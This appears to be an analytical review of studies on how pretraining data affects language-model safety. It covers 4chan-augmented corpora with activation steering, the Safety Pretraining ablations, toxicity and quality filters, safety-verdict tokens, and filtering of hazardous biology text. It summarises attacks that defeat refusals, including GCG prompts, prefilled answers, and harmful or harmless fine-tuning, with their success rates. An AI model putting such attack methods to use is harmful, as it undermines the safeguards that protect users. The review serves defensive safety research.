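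The researchers looked for this in the language models with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only a model's activations, and higher accuracy suggests that the model separates the two more cleanly. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through the C4-only model and the 25% model and fitted one probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Average accuracy on held-out statements was higher in the 25% model (p = 0.0002; 95% interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points). This model also had more heads with very accurate probes.

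The test appears to treat the heads as its sample. Like adding prompts to a safety test, this does not account for variation between seeds, so the p-value applies to these two models and not to the two corpora in general.

Activation steering uses the probe directions to change a model's output without retraining it. While the model writes, the researcher shifts its activations x away from the toxicity direction v by some strength α:

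x′ = x − αv

The shift lowers the activation along v by α and changes the activation along any other concept u by −α(v · u). A shift of 10 units therefore lowers the activation along u by 8 if the overlap between the two directions is 0.8, but by only 2 if the overlap is 0.2. Steering should do less damage when the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts. Li and colleagues steered the 30 heads with the best probes at three strengths and measured the damage by the loss on ordinary web text.

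### Why the ranking reverses

The scores for the C4-only model and the 10% model were as follows, with lower numbers better in every column.

| Corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
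| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The reversal is an interaction between the data and the steering. On ToxiGen, adding 4chan posts raised toxicity by 8 points without steering and lowered it by 20 points under weak steering, an interaction of −28 points. Weak steering reduced toxicity by only 5 points in the C4-only model, but by 33 in the 10% model. The C4-only model therefore ranks as safer when researchers test the base models and as less safe when they test the steered ones.

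Comparing the models at equal steering strengths is not entirely fair, because steering also damages them, and by different amounts. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 in the 10% model and 0.12 in the C4-only model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28 respectively. This fits poorly with the entanglement account, which predicts less damage in the model that has seen more toxic text, though the same nominal strength may push the 10% model further.

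Comparing the models at equal loss avoids this problem. Under weak steering, the 10% model has a loss of 2.65. Interpolating between the C4-only model's settings at that loss gives scores of about 34.5 on ToxiGen and 23.9 on Real Toxicity Prompts, so the 10% model is ahead by 18 points on ToxiGen and 4 on Real Toxicity Prompts. At a loss of 2.85, its advantage is 13 points on ToxiGen and less than half a point on Real Toxicity Prompts. The reversal on ToxiGen therefore holds whichever comparison is used, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it depends on the strength of steering.

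Ordinary post-training gave a similar pattern. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the C4-only model, 27.5 for the 10% model and 26.9 for the 15% model, with little difference in loss. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced a much smaller improvement, from 39.3 to 37.5 at best. These results make it less likely that the reversal is specific to steering. Cleaner training text also led to a worse safety result in the Safety Pretraining project, where attack success rose after training on safe text only.

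The evidence on harmful requests is weaker. Li and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the C4-only model and 82% of those to the 10% model. Under strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. If the two samples were independent, the 7.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, ignoring variation between seeds. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's predictions far more than the C4-only model's, and a model that writes badly may fail to give a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

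### What else the 4chan posts changed

The amount of C4 was constant, so the 4chan posts did not replace any clean text. Apart from noise between seeds, the differences must therefore come from what the researchers added.

Adding 4chan text to C4 changed corpus size, source and toxicity at once. The total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, or by about 28%, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. Their training data also contained more abuse and a second source with its own slang, short replies and political arguments. All of these increase with the 4chan share, so the six corpora alone can't separate their effects.

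The stated sizes don't quite match the stated shares. If 4chan posts made up 25% of the largest corpus, the corpus would contain 20.1 / 0.75 = 26.8 billion tokens. If they equalled 25% of the C4 text, the total would be 25.1 billion. The stated total of 25.7 billion implies that the posts made up about 22% of the corpus, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result, but the exact share of 4chan posts is uncertain.

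The appendix partly controls for training length by comparing the MMLU accuracy of checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Longer training therefore can't explain the slight gain from moderate amounts of 4chan text, which also appears in the main text. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for toxicity, probes or steering.

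Training length is still unlikely to explain the main effect. The 10% corpus was only about 11% larger than C4 alone, and general benchmark scores stayed flat. Beyond 10%, training continued to get longer but steered toxicity started to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model. For training length to explain this pattern, longer training would have to reduce toxicity up to 10% and then be outweighed by some other effect.

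A more serious rival explanation is that the forum's subject matter, rather than its toxicity, produced the effect. Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but the dataset they cite doesn't support that. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board and scored them with Perspective API. Only 37% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The board's users often discuss race, religion and nationality, which are also the subjects of many ToxiGen statements. A model could learn to represent statements about these groups more clearly by reading about them, whatever the tone. That could explain why the steered advantage is much larger on ToxiGen than on Real Toxicity Prompts, though other explanations are possible.

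### The missing controls

Three more corpora would separate these explanations. Each would contain the original 20.1 billion tokens of C4 plus 2.2 billion tokens of other text, so that the added text makes up 10% of the corpus and all three have the same token budget.

| Text added to C4 | Compare with | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| More C4 | Nothing added | Training length |
| 4chan posts with low toxicity scores | More C4 | Forum source |
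| 4chan posts with high toxicity scores | 4chan posts with low toxicity scores | Toxicity |

The existing dataset is almost large enough. The 25% corpus used about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text. If posts scoring above and below 0.5 have the same average length, about 3.5 billion of those tokens came from the milder posts and 2.1 billion from the more toxic ones, so either group could supply slightly less than 10% of a corpus. Pretraining on the three new corpora, with two seeds each, would take fewer than 1,200 GPU-hours at the speed that Li and colleagues report.

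Toxic and mild posts probably also differ in topic and length, so the researcher would need to match them on both. The forum comparison also mixes the effect of 4chan's style with the benefit of having any second source. Adding the same number of tokens from a politer forum would help separate the two.

Another check would need no pretraining. In the toy experiment, Li and colleagues compared the rare features with the common ones in the same model. They could make a similar comparison in the language models by fitting probes for concepts unrelated to toxicity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If those probes were also more accurate in the 25% model, the likelier explanation would be a general effect of longer or more varied training.

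Nobody seems to have published a replication with these controls. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to toxic text, identifying harmful tokens in the training data and suppressing their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than without this suppression. This is consistent with the steering result, since Li and colleagues also found that base models trained on less toxic text were less toxic. A direct comparison would require steering both kinds of model and measuring toxicity at equal loss.

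### Filtering toxic text from a single corpus

An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), varied toxicity without adding a new source. The researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some on C4 after removing documents with high Perspective toxicity scores, and others on C4 after a quality filter had removed documents unlike sources such as Wikipedia and books. Because they applied the two filters separately, we can compare the filters' effects.

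Toxicity filtering and quality filtering had mostly opposite effects. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output, but it made the models worse at recognising toxicity and, at most thresholds, at answering questions. Quality filtering improved both abilities but increased toxic output. If a developer applied both filters, their effects on toxic output could cancel out.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have worsened after toxicity filtering because less data remained. Comparing three of their corpora that are similar in size helps to test this explanation. Question answering improved by 1.2% after a quality filter that kept 73% of the data, and fell by 2.0% after a toxicity filter that kept 76%. It fell by 3.1% after an inverted quality filter that removed the best documents and also kept 73%. Corpus size can't explain these differences. But the study had no control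 in which documents were deleted at random, so corpus size could still explain part of the fall after toxicity filtering. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

Toxicity and quality overlapped, as in Parmar and colleagues' survey of web text. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality scores than documents with low ones. Books are one likely reason, since they contain well-edited prose along with profanity and sexual content. Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing books cut the corpus by 7% and toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages, cut the corpus by 27% but toxic output by only 2.1%. Removing Wikipedia, 2% of the corpus, raised toxic output by 4.2%. The source of the text mattered more than the amount, which is another reason to want a non-toxic forum control for the 4chan experiment.

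Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) controlled for corpus size in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models similar to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on a corpus of about 100 million words. Removing the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences and slightly lowered their language scores. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered the language scores by the same amount but reduced bias less. The lower language scores therefore came from having less text, while most of the reduction in bias came from removing toxic and hateful sentences in particular.

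Trhlik and colleagues conclude that removing toxicity itself reduces bias, but in another of their experiments, bias fell only slightly when a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences in neutral language and kept their meaning. If toxic wording were the main cause, rewriting should have helped almost as much as deletion. The subject matter of the sentences may have been responsible, or, as the researchers suggest, the rewriting model may have added its own biases. They measured bias rather than toxic output, in models far too small to follow instructions, so the experiment is more useful as an example of a control than as evidence of what caused the 4chan effect.

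### What harm filters remove besides harm

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of people each one removed, sorted by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. Two filters used lists of offensive words, three used toxicity classifiers, and two kept only text that resembled a high-quality source. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any language models on the filtered text.

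The filters flagged different text as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. One word list mostly caught sexual terms, while the other's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". An experiment with "toxicity filtering" therefore tests one particular filter, and switching to another may change which kinds of text are removed as well as how much.

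Word lists and toxicity classifiers also tended to remove women more often than men. The word list used to build C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it wasn't among the most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. Removing sexual content thus changed which people the corpus described.

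The quality filters removed far more text but were poor at removing harmful text. The filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all mentions and about 90% of those in sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. The filter trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, kept 55% of all mentions and 69% of the harmful ones. Both filters therefore raised the concentration of harmful text in the corpus, the OpenWebText filter by about a quarter. This may be why quality filtering made models more toxic in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, who used a similar classifier.

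The 4chan experiment added posts to the standard version of C4, which excludes every page that contains a word from its list, including pages that use the word in a medical or news context. The posts therefore restore some of the missing vocabulary as well as adding abuse. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the word filter. Steering a model trained on that version would show whether ordinary uses of these words are enough to make toxicity easier to remove.

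## Safety Pretraining: several data changes added in sequence

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined five changes to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They restricted the web text to the safest documents, rewrote harmful text in a safer form, added synthetic refusals and moral lessons, and inserted a warning tag in unsafe text. Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers introduced the changes one after another and measured attack success at each stage, so the effect attributed to each change may depend on its place in the order.

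### How the researchers made the safety data

Safety Pretraining scored web text for safety from 0 to 5, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller text classifier. A score of 0 means the text is suitable for any audience, including children, and a 5 means it contains things like hate speech, violent threats or instructions for crimes. The scale is strict. Mild profanity is enough for a 1, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs for a 2, and a brief mention of weapons or self-harm for a 3. The researchers also preferred classifiers that missed little unsafe text, even if they flagged some harmless pages.

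An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then took the text that scored 1 to 3 and rewrote it for middle-school students. Each prompt asked for one of seven styles, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between parent and child. The model had to keep the ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

A language model turned text that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and may suggest an alternative. To produce the moral education texts, a language model rewrote dialogues of this kind as educational web pages in the third person, keeping the ethical message of the refusal. The refusals and the moral education texts therefore overlap in content and differ mainly in format.

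### Attack success at each stage

All the models received instruction tuning (post-training on example conversations), which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Almost no attacks succeeded after that, whatever the pretraining data, so this test could not distinguish the models. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. The ablation compares attack success after this step, so it measures how well refusals persist through later training.

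| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rephrased text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With the warning tag | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Adding rephrased text then lowered attack success by 10.2 points. In their preprint, they compare this model with the one trained on raw text. Attack success was only 5.2 points lower in that comparison, which combines the effects of filtering and rephrasing. Neither figure measures the effect of adding rephrased text to unfiltered data.

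The ablation gives a single rate per stage and no estimate of seed noise. If these models vary as much as the billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues tested, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.9 points (3.44 × √2). The rise from filtering and the fall from moral education would then each be about one standard error, the fall from refusals 1.7, and the fall from rephrasing 2.1. Chang and colleagues used a different safety test, so these figures are only a rough guide. The total fall of about 30 points is far too large to be noise.

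### The credit for moral education

By the preprint's figures, adding refusals lowered attack success more than adding moral education did, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1. The relative reduction was also larger, at 25% of the remaining attack success compared with 20%. A heading in the preprint nevertheless attributes the largest gain to moral education. The text under the heading describes 20.0% as the lowest attack success rate in the study, so the researchers may have meant the best cumulative result.

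The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, contains no such ranking. It treats refusals and the moral reasoning behind them as one component. Together they lowered attack success by 13.6 points, the largest fall in the table if they count as one step. The data therefore support a strong claim about the pair, but only a weak one about which half matters more. The gap between their separate reductions, 8.5 and 5.1 points, depends on three models, with the middle one counted twice, and would have a standard error of about 8 points.

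Even without noise, the sequence could not separate the effects of moral education and refusals, because Safety Pretraining measured moral education only on top of refusals. It did not report a model with moral education and no refusals. If such a model had an attack success rate of 28.5%, the two effects would add up, and moral education would lower the rate by 5.1 points with or without refusals. If the rate were 20.0%, moral education would lower it by 13.6 points by itself, and adding refusals would have no further effect. If it were 33.6%, moral education would help only in combination with refusals. The second case is at least plausible, since one set of texts is a rewritten version of the other.

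### What else changed with each step

Restricting the corpus to text with a score of 0 removed much more than harmful material. The scoring rules can exclude a news report on a shooting or a page with informal medical advice. They can also exclude text that condemns a crime or warns readers about it, which may be the text that teaches a model to treat the subject with care. The filter also left fewer distinct documents, so the same token budget involved more repetition. Any of these effects, or chance, could have raised attack success.

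The rephrased text brought the sensitive topics back, but it was written by a model more than four times as large as the one in training and already trained to behave as a careful assistant. A small model may pick up some of that behavior from anything the larger model writes, even a lesson on photosynthesis. The rephrasing also created new, distinct text, which may have made up for documents that the filter removed.

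Adding the refusals also introduced dialogues between a user and an assistant, the format later used for instruction tuning. A model trained on this format throughout pretraining might retain its instruction tuning better during the mathematics fine-tuning, even if none of the dialogues contained a refusal. The source material also changed, from moderately harmful text to the most harmful. Adding moral education changed the format back to prose and increased the total amount of safety text, so the last 5.1 points may come from the larger amount rather than the new kind of content.

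General capability barely changed. Mean accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% for raw text, 42.7% for the safest text, 43.5% with rephrased text, and 42.9% with refusals and moral education together. However, the benchmarks were a weak test of harm to capability, because scores on some of them were already too low to fall much. On CommonsenseQA, all the models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. On MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%, they scored 27% to 29%, and on GSM8K no model scored above 8%. The comparison also left out the model with the warning tag.

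### The warning tag

The tag is a special token that the researchers inserted at random positions in text scored as unsafe, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the sequence length. They never put it in safe text, so the model could learn to associate it with harm. If tagging required returning raw unsafe text to the corpus, then this step also reversed part of the filtering.

The researchers made two other changes at this step. For models with tags, they added tagged completions as 10% of the instruction tuning data and kept the rest of the mixture the same. They also developed SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the tag while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates most likely to have the warning tag as their next token, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

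SafeBeam cannot have affected the figures from 38.8% to 20.0%, because those models had not learned the tag. In their main comparison, the researchers tested safety-pretrained models with and without SafeBeam at every stage of training. They do not name the decoding method where they report the fall to about 8%, so that figure may include an effect of SafeBeam. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags as substantially less effective without SafeBeam.

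Safety Pretraining compares using tags in pretraining with using them only in instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, attack success was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. The paper concludes that the tags must be introduced during pretraining. But the model that got tags only in instruction tuning had standard pretraining. If that means raw web text, as in the paper's other comparisons, the two models also differ in filtering, rephrasing, refusals and moral education.

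| Pretraining text | No tags | Tags in instruction tuning only | Tags in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | about 30% | not reported |
| Safety data | 20.0% | not reported | about 8% |

Adding tags to the instruction tuning lowered attack success by about 9 points in the model trained on raw text. If it lowered the rate by the same amount in the model trained on safety data, that rate would fall from 20% to about 11%, and the tags in pretraining would account for only 3 of the 22 points. If it instead lowered the rate by the same proportion, a little under a quarter, the rate would fall to between 15% and 16%, and the tags in pretraining would account for about 7 points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the full set of changes works better than tagged instruction tuning alone, but weak evidence that the timing of the tags made the difference.

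Choosing the tag rate also introduces a small selection effect. The researchers tried tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of the sequence and kept the rate with the lowest attack success. If the three rates were equally good and single runs had a standard error of 3.44 points, the best of the three would look about 3 points better than the average by chance.

### The runs that would separate the causes

Testing the main rival explanations for the first four steps would take only five new pretraining runs, far fewer than a full factorial design, because each new model can be compared with an existing one.

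| What the run would test | New model | Existing model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or loss of text | Raw text after random deletion of an equal share | Safest text only |
| Harmful topics or any text by a stronger model | Safest text, plus harmless pages rewritten in the same seven styles | With rephrased text |
| Refusals or dialogue format | Dialogues about harmless requests in place of refusals | With refusals |
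| Moral education without refusals | Rephrased text and moral education | With rephrased text |
| Moral lessons or more safety text | Extra refusals in place of moral education | With moral education |

The substitute text should be the same length as the original and replace the same web text. It should also enter training at the same point, because the timing of safety data is a separate design choice, as Sam and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* A developer who can do only one run should probably choose the fourth, which completes a two-by-two design for refusals and moral education and is directly relevant to the claim about the largest gain.

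One seed per model would be enough to detect only large effects. Getting to three seeds for each of the five new models and the five existing ones would take 25 new runs. Even then, a 5.1-point difference would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero at the noise level Chang and colleagues found.

Separating the effects of the tag step would take less compute. Giving the 20.0% model the tagged instruction tuning would fill the missing cell for safety data without new pretraining, and testing the tagged model with both decoding methods would need no training. If the tag step did return raw unsafe text to the corpus, one more pretraining run with the same text but no tags would separate the effect of the text from that of the tags.

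*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) lists four released models that form part of a factorial design: one trained on rephrased text alone, one with tags added, one with refusals added, and one with both. Researchers could fine-tune these four on GSM8K to estimate how much the effect of tags depends on refusals, although the tagged models would still differ in their instruction tuning.

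### The same models under other attacks

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies filtering text on hazardous biology, ran further tests on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models: the baseline and one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It attacked both models and had GPT-4o grade their answers to 250 held-out harmful requests on whether they attempted to comply and whether they would work.

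The filter improved or reduced safety depending on the attack. After both models were fine-tuned on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the baseline. When examples of compliance were instead placed in the prompt, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. Both models held up fairly well against automatically optimised prompts and direct manipulation of their activations, and their general capability was similar. In the original ablation, the filter also reduced safety after mathematics fine-tuning.

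O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. On their account, filtering protects against behaviour that needs precise information, such as a laboratory procedure. It protects much less against behaviour that only needs a certain style, such as insults or a willingness to try to answer a harmful request, because the model can pick up the style from a few examples. They caution that models this small may not represent larger ones.

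These tests make it less likely that the poor result for filtering came from one choice of prompts or fine-tuning data. They don't address the confounds in the training data, because the filtered model still lacks many topics as well as toxic language. Any chance weakness from its pretraining run would also appear in both sets of tests.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, worked on both models. For these attacks, the choice of post-training seems to have mattered more than the filter.

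### Safety verdicts in both training stages

Like the warning tag, the method of Li, Tang and colleagues changes both pretraining and post-training, and they included a control for this. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to add a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. They put the end-of-document token after each unsafe verdict so that the model learns to stop there. Each verdict refers to the text just before it, whereas the warning tags were placed randomly. They also added verdicts to the instruction-tuning answers.

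Safety Pretraining trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The baseline had no verdicts, a control had them only in post-training, and the full method had them in both stages. Apart from noise, the difference between the control and the full method is due to the verdicts in pretraining. The model trained with the full method recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the control, though its precision was lower (94.9% against 97.8%). It also resisted prompt-based attacks better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Both models stayed robust after harmless fine-tuning, but under harmful fine-tuning the control soon stopped giving verdicts.

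The tag experiment lacks this comparison for safety data. The two-by-two design is still missing a model with verdicts in pretraining and ordinary post-training, so the interaction between the stages remains unknown. The verdicts and the instruction to stop after an unsafe verdict were also introduced together, so their separate effects are unclear.

The researchers also compared their method with the released *Safety Pretraining* model. After harmful fine-tuning, attack success on that model exceeded 75% without SafeBeam and 60% with it. Attack success stayed low for the model with verdicts. The two models also differ in their pretraining text and instruction tuning, so the gap doesn't show that verdicts work better than rephrasing and refusals.

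To compare methods more cleanly, the researchers built a small world of invented facts about medical compounds and their effects. Text counted as unsafe only if it started from a harmful outcome and named a compound that causes it. They trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens, then attacked them by writing the first words of the model's answer or by fine-tuning on harmless data.

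| Training data | Attack success, prefilled answer | Attack success, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe text rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Unsafe text removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model was trained on text stating which compounds cause heart failure, and when asked how to cause it, could often work back from the effect to a compound. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought attack success close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting did worse than removal in this artificial world, while in *Safety Pretraining* adding rewritten text lowered attack success. One possible reason is that attacks in the artificial world succeed by extracting a specific fact, which a rewritten warning may still contain, whereas the tests in *Safety Pretraining* depend more on whether the model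 complies with a harmful request.

The low attack success rates for verdicts in the fine-tuning tests on real text also depended on the developer's control over the model. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the attacker's data for every model. For the model with verdicts, they also changed the chat template so that each answer began with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these measures, that model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers removed both measures at once, so the figures don't separate their effects.

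## Removing documents on hazardous biology: what was removed, what replaced it and how it was tested

O'Brien and colleagues base their distinction between knowledge and propensity partly on their main experiment. They removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then measured what the models knew and whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

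Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, half from web pages and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and instruction and question-and-answer data. The architecture, training settings and token budget were the same for every model, and the main comparison used base models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this allows causal claims about filtering, which is true as long as "filtering" covers everything that changed with the filter, including the harmless documents it removed and the replacement text.

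The knowledge test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 questions with four options each. Experts wrote it to measure proxy knowledge, facts that are harmless in themselves but related to work on biological weapons. The researchers used two versions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes the question and all the options. In the cloze version, the prompt includes only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Guessing scores 25% on both.

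| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Lambada | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

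The general average also includes two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and HellaSwag. The paper calls the second row the strong filter and the third row the weak filter.

All four filtered models score well below the unfiltered one, by an average of 7.6 points on multiple choice and 10.8 points on the cloze version. The standard deviation among the four filtered models' scores is only about one point. The comparison includes only one unfiltered model, so it can't show how much that model's score would vary between seeds, but chance seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

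### What the filters removed

Both filters start from a keyword list. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics and checked each term for relevance, which left 6,178 terms. The keyword filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The two-stage filter passes the same documents to a small classifier and removes only those the classifier flags. It removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents.

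Most of what the keyword filter removed was probably harmless. To train the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. Llama labeled only 11% of them as containing proxy knowledge, even though they told it to flag borderline cases. If these documents are typical, the keyword filter removed almost eight harmless documents for each one that contained proxy knowledge, and the documents it was right to remove made up only about 1% of the pretraining corpus.

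Even the two-stage filter made obvious mistakes. It removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia page about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. The filtered models' training data therefore contained less general biomedicine and news from the pandemic years, as well as less about the target topics.

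Losing the harmless documents seems to have had little effect on the scores. Two-stage filtering throughout kept many of them, and the resulting model still scored about as low as the strong-filter model. The researchers also generated 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with the abstract in the prompt they came close to the unfiltered model. They can evidently read biology and handle the question format, so they mostly lack facts.

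It is less clear which documents would have supplied those facts, since a harmless paper on vaccines may still help with a WMDP-Bio question. One released model could help to answer this, but it is missing from the benchmark results. Its filter used a much more lenient classifier threshold and removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the midtraining documents. If this model scored as low as the other filtered models, the harmless documents would have made little difference. A higher score would be ambiguous, because the lenient filter may also have missed some hazardous documents. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can also reduce the loss of harmless text.

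### Repeated text and replacement text

The filtered models had less text but still trained on 550 billion tokens, so they made slightly more than one pass through their data. If the removed documents were of average length, a model with the keyword filter trained on each remaining pretraining document 1.09 times on average. The true figure is probably a little higher, because long documents are more likely to contain two terms from the list.

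Repetition on this scale can't plausibly explain a large loss of one kind of knowledge, but it matters more for the claim that filtering did not harm general performance. The filtered models got about 9% more training on text outside the filtered topics, which may have offset some of the harm from losing the filtered text. The general scores therefore reflect both the filtering and the extra training.

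In midtraining, the weak filter also changed which documents replaced the removed ones. O'Brien and colleagues used replacements that matched the keyword list but passed the classifier, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. If each removed document had one replacement, the midtraining data had roughly the following composition.

| Midtraining documents | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
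|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match, classifier flags it | 4.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword match, classifier approves it | 4.40% | 9.36% | 0% |
| No keyword match | 90.64% | 90.64% | 100% |

The replacements may have been second copies of approved documents already in the mix, in which case the weak-filter model was trained on each approved document about twice.

The strong-filter and weak-filter models use the same pretraining data, and both probably continue from the same pretrained checkpoint, since the release contains only one with the keyword filter. If so, chance differences in pretraining can't explain a gap between them. But their midtraining data differ in the share of documents removed, the use of a classifier, and the replacement text. The weak-filter model scores 1.6 points higher on MMLU and 6.8 points higher on Lambada. Either the more precise filter or the extra scientific text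 could have caused these gains. A third midtraining run could separate the two explanations by using the two-stage filter and replacing the removed documents with ordinary midtraining text.

The Lambada scores should be read with some caution because the unfiltered model scores 47.1% in the main comparison and 51.9% in another table of the same paper. The weak-filter model scores 54.1% in both, so its advantage over the unfiltered model is 7.0 or 2.2 points, depending on the table.

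### Which combinations of filter and stage exist

O'Brien and colleagues released a finished model for each combination marked "yes" below.

| Pretraining filter | No midtraining filter | Lenient two-stage | Two-stage | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | no | no |
| Lenient two-stage | no | yes | no | no |
| Two-stage | no | no | yes | yes |
| Keywords | no | no | yes (weak filter) | yes (strong filter) |

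The names of the released models are easy to misread. The "e2e-weak-filter" model uses the two-stage filter in both stages of training, whereas the paper's weak filter uses only keywords in pretraining.

The four models in the lower right form a complete two-by-two design, so they can be used to estimate the effect of a stricter filter at each stage. Replacing the two-stage filter with the stricter keyword-only filter in midtraining raises the multiple-choice score by 1.4 points and lowers the cloze score by 1.4 points, averaged over the two pretraining filters. The same change in pretraining lowers the multiple-choice score by 1.3 points and barely changes the cloze score. A single multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points just from the limited number of questions, so none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero, and the strictness of the filter had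 no clear effect on proxy knowledge within this range.

This design can't show how much filtering each stage contributed to the effect, because every filtered model in the table had its data filtered in both stages. Pretraining had ten times as many tokens as midtraining, but the researchers deliberately put more scientific text than usual into the midtraining mix so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, and a model may retain more of what it is trained on last. Filtering only the midtraining data might have produced anywhere from almost none of the effect to most of it.

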